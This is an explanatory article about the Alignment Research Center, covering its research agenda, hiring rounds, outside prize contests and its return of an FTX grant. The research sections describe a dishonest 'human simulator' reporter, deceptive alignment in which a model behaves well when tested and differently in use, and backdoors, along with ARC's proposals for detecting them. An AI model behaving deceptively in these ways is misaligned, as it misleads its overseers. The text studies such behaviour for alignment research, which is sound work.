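# Hiring, funding and leadership announcements of the Alignment Research Center

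## What ARC is and the research its job advertisements describe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want them to. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, published on 27 April, Christiano (2021) described it as "a new non-profit focused on intent alignment research", meaning research on making AI systems try to do what their operators want. He had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to his profile on the website of METR, an organisation that began inside ARC. ARC is not connected to the ARC Prize or the ARC-AGI benchmark.

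The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its website that its mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. It expects today's training methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. Practitioners might adapt in time, but ARC thinks working out methods in advance would lower the risk. ARC's research staff has been small. When it published the call for researchers *ARC is hiring!* at the end of 2021, its researchers were Christiano and Mark Xu, and it hoped to add one or two more. By mid-2023 the theory team had three permanent members, Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton, plus zero to three temporary members at any time. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs trainees with alignment researchers, still lists ARC as a small research group.

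Until late 2023, ARC had two teams, a theory team and ARC Evals, which tested what AI models could do. Beth Barnes led ARC Evals, and in March 2023 she published more detail on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's list of updates, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December 2023 it became a separate non-profit under the name METR.

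ARC has described its theory in three rather different ways in its job advertisements. The 2022 and 2023 descriptions are out of date, and the current one dates from 2025.

### The 2022 call: eliciting latent knowledge

ARC posted *ARC is hiring!*, about hiring for early 2022, on 14 December 2021, according to the *Alignment Research Center* index on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong. ARC told readers that the best way to understand its work was to read a report it had just published, Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). It said they should apply if they felt excited about proposing "the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples" in the report. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it internally believes.

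The running example is an AI system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out whichever actions lead to footage they like. But some action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good. A predictor that gets the footage right in such a case must contain information about the tampering, and ELK is the problem of extracting that information.

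An obvious first attempt is to give the predictor a second output, called a "reporter", that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it still answers honestly in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for a way this training could fail. Suppose the predictor uses a Bayes net (a web of variables linked by probabilities), and people reason with a different, simpler one. Training might produce an honest reporter, called the direct translator, which translates the predictor's variables into the human ones and reads off the answer. But it might equally produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage and gives that answer. The human simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever a person would be fooled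 into thinking so. On the easy cases, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score, so the training data doesn't favour the honest one. If the people labelling the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the direct translator.

This was one round of what the report describes as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. The strategy has to handle the breaker's case even if it is unlikely, as long as a predictor could work that way.

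ARC opened the game to outsiders by offering prizes, and *ELK prize results* contains a good short example of a round. When the footage shows a diamond, the human simulator always answers that the diamond is there, whereas the direct translator sometimes answers that it is not. So a builder might reward reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker replies that a reporter can earn this reward dishonestly by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a world consistent with the footage, then describing that world. ARC acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could describe a failure of this sort for every strategy it had thought of so far.

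The method saves work because a researcher can discard most algorithms on paper without building anything. ARC acknowledges that it may miss strategies that work because real models have some helpful structure that the imagined worst case lacks. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as making sense philosophically but being hard to turn into experiments on existing models.

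### The 2023 call: heuristic arguments

In 2023 ARC still gave ELK as its aim, but it had spent the previous year or so mostly on one approach to it. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC described this approach as a framework for "formal heuristic arguments" about neural networks. It compared explanations by whether they are confident and final or uncertain and open to revision, and by whether a human can understand them or a machine can verify them. A formal proof is final, and a machine can verify it. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's weights into programs people can follow, produces explanations that humans can understand but that later findings may overturn. ARC wanted arguments that a machine can verify but that remain open to revision.

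*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) laid the groundwork. It starts from the common habit of treating events as independent until someone finds a link between them. If two events each have a probability of 10% and nobody knows of a link, the default estimate that both happen is 10% × 10% = 1%. The estimate rises to 10% if someone then notices that the second event always accompanies the first, and drops to zero if someone notices that the two exclude each other.

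Those figures are close to the ones in the paper's main example, which is about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A number near 10,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, x and x + 2 have about a 1% chance of both being prime, so one would expect about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same reasoning also gives 1% for x and x + 1, but the real chance is zero because one of the two is even. The known corrections for twin primes are milder, raising the estimate by about 30% over large ranges, but nobody can rule out a further correction without a proof.

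Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure for this, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a statement and a set of arguments and always return a number, its best guess given those arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement unless the proof is valid. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, including that its estimates add up as expected values do and that an irrelevant or repeated argument changes nothing. They knew of no estimator with all six, and they gave up on a further desirable property, that each new valid argument brings the estimate closer to the truth.

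The authors took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they had to judge for themselves which arguments were convincing. The estimate also covers only number theory, which is very different from neural networks.

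The link back to the diamond is a proposal called mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC set out in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It has two steps:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and find the explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a diamond there. ARC calls this the "normal reason".
2. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction.

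Suppose the picture normally stays the same because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The usual explanation no longer applies, so the system raises a flag, and nobody has to understand how the robbery worked. This method checks whether the model handles an input in an unusual way, even if the input itself looks normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs.

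ARC hoped that this would also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is being trained, then behaves differently once in use. ARC suggested testing it first on backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model to change its output, because researchers know that two different mechanisms are at work in those cases.

All of this depends on having the explanations. ARC conceded that it had no adequate definition of an explanation and that finding explanations for real model behaviour might be impossible. By 2023, however, its work had led to concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so in its call for applicants it mainly sought people from those fields.

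### From 2025: competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on heuristic arguments sought better estimates of mathematical quantities but had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. ARC researcher Eric Neyman made this point in *Competing with sampling*, a progress report of 18 November 2025 that also invites applications. ARC's new standard was random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs.

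Sampling is a good method, but it is inefficient at finding rare failures, which matters a great deal for safety. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a million, a tester needs about a million random inputs to expect a single failure, and even then has a 37% chance of seeing none. Training the model to fail less often is harder still if each measurement of the failure rate requires millions of runs.

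Knowing a model's structure can get around this. Neyman imagines a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's workings show that the three are independent, their probabilities multiply, as in the 10% × 10% calculation, and the chance of catastrophe is about one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this chance by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

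ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. In Neyman's formulation, for every network architecture M there exists an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the network's parameters there exists an explanation π, at most proportional in length to θ, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator meets three requirements:

1. It runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), which is the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
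2. Its error is competitive with sampling. Write c for a randomly chosen context and x for the random input. Then E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator is allowed the time of about 10,000 runs, up to a constant factor, and has to be at least as accurate on average as the mean of 10,000 samples. The context c prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, which it could do if there were only one number to estimate. With many possible contexts, a short explanation has to describe something real about the network.

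Neyman acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and never assume that inputs it has not checked resemble those it has. Suppose a simple heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling those inputs would give an estimate of 1. Without further explanation, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would revise its estimate only for the hundred inputs it had checked. That answer may seem odd, but sampling can mislead when a model behaves well whenever it is being tested, since it may behave differently otherwise.

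ARC's ultimate aim is to beat sampling, but it only asks that an estimator match sampling on every network. This is because some networks contain parts that are effectively random, where no method can do much better than checking cases one by one. ARC hopes that an estimator that meets this goal will do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit, but it has not proved this.

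The best evidence so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simplest standard kind of neural network, and "random" means that its weights are random numbers, as they are before training. The paper's algorithm summarises the values in each layer by their means, their covariances and, where more accuracy is needed, higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. It uses the weights to calculate how this summary changes from each layer to the next, up to the output, without running any inputs through the network.

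For networks of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, provided that the required accuracy is high enough and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers, a width of 256 and the more common ReLU activation, their method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage also grew for rarer events, which are the ones ARC cares about.

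This is a solid result about untrained networks. Random weights have no structure to explain, so π can be empty. The experiment therefore tests the estimator but not the explanations, and trained networks need both. As of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. On the general problem of finding structure and giving it to an estimator, an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity conceded in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

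### What carried over

Wu and colleagues use an older method, cumulant propagation, which first appeared in an appendix to the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. Fixing its problems was one of the sample research tasks in the 2023 call. ARC also still insists on the worst case, in the words "for every setting of the parameters", and its website still sends readers to the ELK report for its wider agenda and research method. The ways outsiders can work on the problem have changed a good deal. The ELK prizes asked for proposals that ARC's researchers would try to refute by argument. ARC has since launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs, a task where anyone can measure progress.

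The plan for using explanations has also changed. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano 2026) describes the new plan as finding mechanistic explanations for how a network behaves in training, using them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then training against those predictions. ARC is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding the explanations for neural networks is tractable. It wants to record structure as training creates it, ideally using no more computation than the training itself, because inspecting the weights afterwards might be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it, and a network's weights might hide their workings in the same way.

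ARC started with honest reporting, which now gets less attention. Christiano still expects explanations to help with it, but thinks the bottleneck is finding explanations at all. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

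## How ARC recruits and what it offers

### The first round, early 2022

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) advertised one or two positions in December 2021, it did not ask for a research record and welcomed people from other fields. It thought people might fit especially well if they were creative, had designed algorithms or proved theorems, or had thought a lot about alignment. It also considered having ideas for ELK a good sign, even if the ideas didn't work. ARC told people to apply if in doubt, because it didn't mind reading a lot of applications.

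Candidates did a two-hour remote interview and then spent a day at ARC's office in Berkeley. ARC preferred to add a longer trial but recognised that not everyone could manage one. It wanted people who could work from the office, though it would discuss remote work with very strong candidates. Full-time salaries ranged from $150,000 to $400,000 a year, depending on experience. Internships lasted one to three months and paid $15,000 a month, equivalent to $180,000 a year.

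ARC also posted the call on discussion forums, in versions that differ slightly. On the Alignment Forum, ARC described a series of one- to two-hour interviews followed by a paid day-long work sample, and gave no pay figure for interns. On the Effective Altruism Forum, it gave the same steps and pay as on its own website. ARC probably updated some copies and not others. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version asked whether ARC took summer interns, which suggests that the call didn't yet state their pay. Both forum versions have a later note that the round had closed but that ARC still accepted applications, with slower replies.

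In the same forum discussion, someone asked how ARC differed from other alignment groups. ARC described its pen-and-paper method and put the odds that its goal was achievable at perhaps 50-50. That estimate was useful to applicants deciding whether to move to Berkeley for the job.

ARC advertised the internships separately on 3 January 2022. They were open to undergraduates, graduate students and people considering a career change, mainly for that summer but also at other times. ARC encouraged interns to work from Berkeley, especially at the start. It later stopped taking applications. At least one intern, Neyman, came back. He first interned at ARC in 2022 and wrote the 2025 progress report on its blog.

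### The 2023 round and the pause

ARC opened its next hiring round on 12 June 2023. It now had a greater need for people with a strong background in a theoretical subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, but it still did not require a research record or earlier work in alignment. It suggested that people judge their fit by looking at its recent problems, which ranged from self-contained puzzles about filling in the missing entries of a matrix to questions it had described only informally.

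The selection process had three steps:

1. a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles;
2. a 30-minute phone call on non-technical matters;
3. a day of interviews at the office.

ARC offered to pay candidates for their time where possible, and aimed to decide within six weeks of an application. It told a prospective applicant that its test questions were generally easier than olympiad problems and that graduates with a relevant background should be able to follow them. It cared more about research ability than about solving puzzles quickly, so it also looked at past research, though it admitted that research ability is very hard to assess. It had no fixed number of posts to fill, but applying early probably gave a small advantage because there was a limit to how fast ARC could grow.

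One reader objected that the call gave people too little reason to drop other work and join ARC. ARC's main advertisement for its work at the time was the paper on the presumption of independence, which set out open problems but explained very little about what solving them would do for AI safety. ARC accepted the objection as reasonable and said that, now that it was hiring again, it needed to explain publicly why the problems mattered.

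The call also said that team members worked on problems mostly alone, checked in with a research adviser about twice a week, and met as a group each week to discuss what to work on next. With only three permanent members, ARC wanted newcomers to help decide the research direction too.

Salaries for most people were still $150,000 to $400,000, and ARC would discuss part-time or remote work in some circumstances. It could also sponsor visas, including the H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled jobs. Most employers have to enter a lottery for new H-1Bs because the US government limits the number each year. ARC was exempt because it was a non-profit, according to ARC Evals' *General Expression of Interest*, a recruitment form from when the evaluations team was still part of ARC. For someone abroad, this may have mattered more than a higher salary elsewhere, since a company that wants to hire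 them can lose the lottery. The form also lists benefits, including long-term disability cover, a mental health allowance, and health insurance with ARC paying more than 90% of the premiums for a top-tier plan.

In January 2024 ARC paused hiring and said it expected to reopen in the second half of the year. People could still register their interest, but ARC did not plan to read their messages until then. It was recruiting again by April 2025, when its website carried its current invitation to researchers. In *Researcher*, an advertisement from about the same period, ARC added machine learning to the fields in which it had concrete problems.

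### Visits as a trial

Most people now join ARC by visiting first. In 2023 ARC offered visiting researcher posts of one to three months to see whether people would suit a full-time job, and expected to invite around half of them to stay. It now offers visits all year, usually for ten weeks, though the length is flexible. ARC can also hire people directly into permanent posts, but the requirements are much higher. In 2023 it expected to do this only for people with a clear research record.

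*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, from December 2025, describes a two-week visit to ARC. The author worked on small research projects that ARC had chosen to suit a background in statistical physics. The account compares ARC to a university computer science lab, with regular meetings to get past obstacles and a lot of arguing at the whiteboard about combinatorics. The office is in Constellation, a shared workspace where 15 to 20 AI safety organisations work and eat together. The author enjoyed the visit a great deal but was a guest, not a candidate, so the account is better evidence of what the work is like than of how ARC decides whom to keep.

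ARC uses a longer trial because a three-hour test can't show how someone copes with a vague problem. An earlier version of MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* warned that ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the right way to state a problem, or working without a precise goal. Many good mathematicians would hate this, and ten weeks is long enough for visitors to learn whether they do. A poor permanent hire would also be expensive for such a small team.

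A graduate student can fit a ten-week visit into a summer, but someone with a permanent job might have to resign to make one, and ARC estimated in 2023 that a visitor had an even chance of getting a post. People with children at school face a similar problem if they live far from Berkeley. Hiring them directly would solve this, but ARC mostly does that with people who already have a research record. So the system probably works worst for people changing fields in mid-career, even though ARC's calls in 2022 and 2023 both welcomed people without a research record.

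Personal contacts can also help, at least with arranging a short stay. The visit described in the 2025 account came about because Mike Winer, a physicist affiliated with ARC, suggested it over dinner after he and the visitor had met at a workshop.

The MATS fellowship is another way to work with ARC before joining. According to the current version of MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, fellows work in ARC's Berkeley office and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. ARC looks for fellows who know mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, and who might want to join full-time by September 2027. In the earlier version, ARC required fellows to be able to do productive research without a formal problem statement. It now lists this only as a preference, perhaps because it has more well-defined problems to offer.

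### The posts advertised in August 2026

Christiano, ARC's founder, advertised two new kinds of job in *Returning to ARC*, the August 2026 post that also announced his return as executive director. Neither is a conventional research job.

The automation lead would get AI models to do as much of ARC's technical work as possible. ARC's researchers already used AI heavily, and Christiano wanted an engineer who could also manage projects. The new hire would make this use of AI more systematic, build better tools, and secure access to models and computing power. A listing for an automation lead in Berkeley on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* appears to be for this job, since the title, timing and duties match. The listed duties include building software that helps AI models work through hard mathematical research tasks, testing new models as they come out, and agreeing with researchers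 on what to automate first. The salary is $200,000 to $600,000, and the application deadline is 1 September 2026. If the listing is ARC's, the top of the range is 50% higher than the $400,000 that ARC advertised for researchers in 2022 and 2023.

The chief of staff would work closely with Christiano and manage everything except the direction of the research. The job would include running the hiring process, managing the operations lead and building up the parts of ARC that don't do research. It would also include communication, funding and project management, which Christiano would otherwise handle. ARC expected to grow quickly over the following months, which would add to this work.

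The post is less clear about when ARC was hiring researchers. Christiano wrote near the top that ARC was currently hiring them, but at the end he promised another researcher hiring round "in the next few months" and linked to an interest form. Both statements can be true if ARC was taking visitors all year and planning a larger round for later.

In November 2026, ARC's website still invited only expressions of interest from "automation engineers" and gave no timeline for hiring any, which appears to conflict with the August post on automation. The wording is probably out of date, since it was already there in April 2025, well before Christiano advertised for an automation lead. Alternatively, ARC may want to appoint the lead before deciding whether to hire engineers.

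### Prizes for outsiders

People can also earn money by working on ARC's problems without a job there. The White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest ARC runs with AIcrowd, opened in May 2026. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants write a program that takes the weights of a random MLP and estimates its average output within a fixed computing budget. The best score goes to the program with the lowest error, adjusted for how much of the budget it uses. "White-box" means using the network's weights instead of only observing its outputs, but ARC allows any method, including sampling.

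ARC first promised at least $100,000 in prizes. In June, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) added $50,000 for an earlier phase, bringing the total to $150,000:

| Prize | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, first place | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Best score, second place | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Best score, third place | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |
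| Total | $50,000 | $100,000 |

There are also smaller community prizes, typically of $500 to $5,000, which can reward useful feedback as well as shared findings.

ARC awards the algorithmic contribution prizes at its discretion. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC looks for the method that most improves its understanding of the problem. It is less interested in entries that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable AI-written code. Entrants may use AI as much as they like but must be open about it, and they should label any explanation of their code that they are unsure about.

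This separate prize mattered because the best scores in Phase 1 mostly came from variations on sampling, the method ARC hopes to beat. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) therefore announced a change from networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep to networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, to make methods like ARC's more competitive. The change makes the contest more useful to ARC's research, but a win for those methods in Phase 2 would not show that they work on deep, narrow networks. Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October 2026.

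ARC also wanted to see how far AI models could get on a problem with a clear score, which is close to what the automation lead would work on. Early evidence suggests that the models do most of the work. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 in Phase 1, found that in nearly all the final write-ups, contestants disclosed that AI agents had largely run the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One contestant produced an 82-page report without opening a code editor during the contest.

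Entering is much easier than visiting, because entrants don't have to pass an interview, move to Berkeley or take ten weeks off. But the pay is very uncertain, and if AIcrowd had divided the Phase 1 prizes equally among the 311 entrants, each would have received about $160. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners have to release their code under an open-source licence, or the prize goes to the next eligible team. Residents of places under comprehensive US, EU, UN or UK sanctions can enter and keep their rank, but AIcrowd can't pay them.

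## The FTX grant and ARC's other funding

ARC depends on donations, and one of its donors, FTX, collapsed in 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers bought, sold and stored digital currencies such as bitcoin. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the money went through several organizations, including the FTX Foundation and the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund alone had awarded $160 million by September 2022.

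In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which couldn't pay them because much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's board resigned the same day, saying it expected the fund to break many of its promises to charities. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Many charities never received the money they were waiting for, but ARC already had its grant and had to decide whether to keep it.

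### The pledge

ARC's *Funding from FTX* is a short statement from around the end of 2022, with one line added in 2024. ARC wrote that it had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022, and that this money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It intended to return the full amount, but said it might not know for some time how to do this responsibly and would set the money aside until then. It added that it might change its decision if the situation changed unexpectedly, for instance if customers and creditors got all their money back anyway.

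This was nearly as much as the $1.43 million ARC spent in all of 2022. But ARC called the decision "particularly straightforward" for itself, because it hadn't spent most of the grant and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had poorer prospects of raising more money and had already spent what they had received, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

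Those reasons concern how much repaying would hurt ARC, not who owns the money. If someone unknowingly accepts a stolen bicycle, the owner's claim to it doesn't weaken because the new rider has come to depend on it. So ARC seems to have held a milder view than the word "belongs" suggests. In that view, customers had a strong claim on the money, but enough hardship for the recipient could outweigh it. That is reasonable, because a charity that has spent a grant in good faith can repay it only by cutting other work or using other donors' money. ARC had itself spent some of the grant and promised to return all of it, so other donors would in effect cover the difference.

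ARC's exception if customers recovered their losses from somewhere else also shows that it was concerned about those losses. If it had objected to keeping the proceeds of a fraud as such, their recovery would have made no difference.

ARC's accounts are consistent with its promise to set the money aside. Intellispect, a site that republishes charities' tax filings, lists "other liabilities" of exactly $1,250,000 for ARC at the end of 2022. The entry doesn't name FTX, but no other explanation seems likely. ARC had about $4.7 million in cash and savings at the time, so it could easily cover the debt. It also appears to have left the grant out of its income for the year. If ARC had counted the grant as a donation and then recorded a debt to return it, it would normally have reported a $1.25 million expense, and its itemised expenses include nothing like that.

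### The repayment

ARC reported in the line it added in 2024 that it had returned the grant to the FTX bankruptcy estate, "less legal and administrative expenses". It did not say how much those expenses were or when it made the payment.

ARC may have made the payment before the note appeared. According to Siviq, another site that republishes tax filings, ARC's only liabilities at the end of 2023 were $277,151 in unpaid bills and similar costs, so the $1.25 million debt was already off its books. ARC's 2024 spending has no entry that could be the repayment. All its grants that year went to METR, the former ARC Evals, and its largest other cost apart from pay was about $650,000 in fees for outside services. The simplest explanation is that ARC paid the estate in 2023 and updated its website some months later. But it could also have removed the debt from its books in 2023, paid in 2024 and subtracted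 the payment from that year's donations, which would leave no separate entry.

### Whether the law required it

A bankruptcy estate can cancel some of the payments a company made before it failed and demand the money back, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. This is called an avoidance action or, informally, a clawback. In the US, the estate can generally recover a payment made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got less than fair value in return.

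Gifts are easy for an estate to recover under these rules. A supplier who sold FTX computers in good faith at a fair price can normally keep the money because FTX got the computers. A charity gives its donor nothing of commercial value, so its good faith doesn't help much. ARC received its grant less than a year before the bankruptcy. The money came from the foundation, not the exchange, but an estate can trace money through intermediaries. The estate would therefore have had a good case, and "if not legally" probably understated it.

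There is a reply to this, which is that repaying might be pointless. An anonymous employee or associate of another charity that the estate had contacted set it out in a forum post, *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*. The argument goes like this:

1. A charity returns its grant to the estate.
2. The charity becomes an unsecured creditor for the amount it returned, and joins the queue with everyone else FTX owes money.
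3. The estate expects to pay general unsecured creditors more than 100% of their claims.
4. The charity therefore gets its money back, and the whole exercise has achieved nothing except to pay some lawyers.

Step 2 is the weak one because it works well for a lender but not for a charity. If FTX repaid a $1 million loan just before it failed and the estate claws the payment back, FTX owes the lender $1 million again. But FTX never owed a charity its donation, so there is no old debt to revive. A commenter on the post made roughly this objection. The author replied that FTX's former managers had valued the charities' work, so the charities had given something in return, and that a judge might find it silly to make them pay. This is a stretch, probably even on the author's own account, because the author was not a lawyer and took most of the legal explanation from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer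 had listed a lack of value given as a reason for a court to refuse such a claim.

The author acknowledged that a charity settling with the estate also usually gives up any further claims. ARC has not mentioned making a claim of its own.

It is unclear whether the estate would have sued ARC. Molly, writing for the in-house legal team of the funder Open Philanthropy, summarised a court-appointed examiner's 2024 findings. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, started with the largest, and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. That averages at most $1.4 million each, so a grant of $1.25 million was well within the range the estate pursued. The anonymous author suspected that the estate might not pursue recipients of up to a few million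 dollars if they had a good case and seemed ready to fight. If so, ARC gave up some bargaining power by announcing early that it would pay.

### Whether customers got their money back

In early 2024 the estate said that it expected to repay customers in full, which was the example ARC had given of something that might change its mind. ARC may have paid in 2023, before this announcement, or in 2024, when full repayment was still a forecast. The court did not approve the repayment plan until October 2024, in its *Order Confirming Chapter 11 Plan* (2024), and payments under the plan came later. ARC had said only that it "may" reconsider, and it has not explained how it weighed the forecast.

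Repayment "in full" means repaying the dollar value of each customer's holdings in November 2022, when FTX filed for bankruptcy and cryptocurrency prices were low. Someone who had $17,000 in cash at FTX gets it back with interest, and has mainly lost the use of the money for a few years. Someone who had one bitcoin also has a claim of about $17,000. Even with 20% added, that claim would have bought only about a third of a bitcoin in October 2024, when one cost more than $60,000. So the estate can truthfully promise full repayment, but many customers remain much worse off than if FTX had kept their coins.

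Payments are still going on. FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026.

This makes ARC's moral argument harder to apply than it looked in 2022. Customers who held bitcoin still have a real grievance, which supports returning the grant. But the plan limits what they can claim, and once the estate can cover those claims, an extra $1.25 million may do little for them. The anonymous author thought that returned grants would go toward government fines. ARC could not have known how the bankruptcy would turn out when it made its pledge, and with billions of dollars still in dispute, it was sensible not to count on a good outcome.

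### What other charities returned

Other recipients made similar decisions on different terms, and ARC's delay was not unusual. The news organisation ProPublica announced in December 2022 that it would return the $1.6 million it had received from the Bankman-Fried family foundation (ProPublica, 2022). It waited until it was clear who should get the money, and reached an agreement with the estate in November 2023.

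GiveWell, which recommends charities and directs donations to them, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary, the New Ventures Fund, and passed it on. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. In May 2024 GiveWell returned $625,000, which was its $750,000 half less $125,000 in costs. It paid from its unrestricted funds, which protected the charities it had supported from clawbacks.

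ARC described its deduction in almost the same words, which suggests that the estate offered similar terms to several charities. But legal costs vary from case to case and aren't proportional to the size of a grant, so GiveWell's one sixth can't be used to estimate what ARC kept. The exact sum may be in the estate's court filings. Finance Magnates reported that FTX had proposed settling small claims without a separate court motion for each and listing the settlements in monthly reports.

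Effective Ventures, a group of charities that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, returned far more. It paid the estate $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. It kept some smaller donations from 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of the total.

### ARC's other funders

ARC had good reason to claim that others would fill the gap. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, had already given ARC $265,000 for general support in March 2022. In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, it recommended another $1,250,000 over two years, according to the grant page *Alignment Research Center* on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that pays many of Open Philanthropy's grants.

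The second grant is exactly the size of the FTX grant. Open Philanthropy may have been replacing the lost money, or both funders may have been responding to the same budget. The grant page describes the money as general support and doesn't mention FTX. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was on ARC's board in 2022, so the funder would have known about ARC's situation either way.

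The largest publicly recorded grant to ARC came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 for ARC's general support, more than twice the next largest sum in that round. Six recommenders estimated how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each recommender. The fund warned that some of the recommended grants might not go ahead.

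Several later grants were for ARC Evals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, recommended $1,401,000 for the evaluations team in July 2023, on a grant page also titled *Alignment Research Center*. The non-profit database Cause IQ, in its profile *Alignment Research Center*, lists $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge for the same team and $1,500,000 from the US arm of Effective Ventures for general support.

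ARC's tax filings give the totals. Donations were only $475,650 in 2021, its first year, and then rose quickly:

| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.47 million | $1.43 million | $3.36 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $6.27 million | $7.13 million |
| 2024 | $5.22 million | $9.05 million | $3.30 million |

These figures overstate the money behind ARC's theoretical research, because all three years include the evaluations work, which ARC did not finish transferring to METR until May 2024. Half of ARC's spending in 2024, about $4.55 million, was a transfer of money and equipment to METR. The theory programme cost about $1.88 million that year, so ARC's finances appear to collapse mostly because its larger team left.

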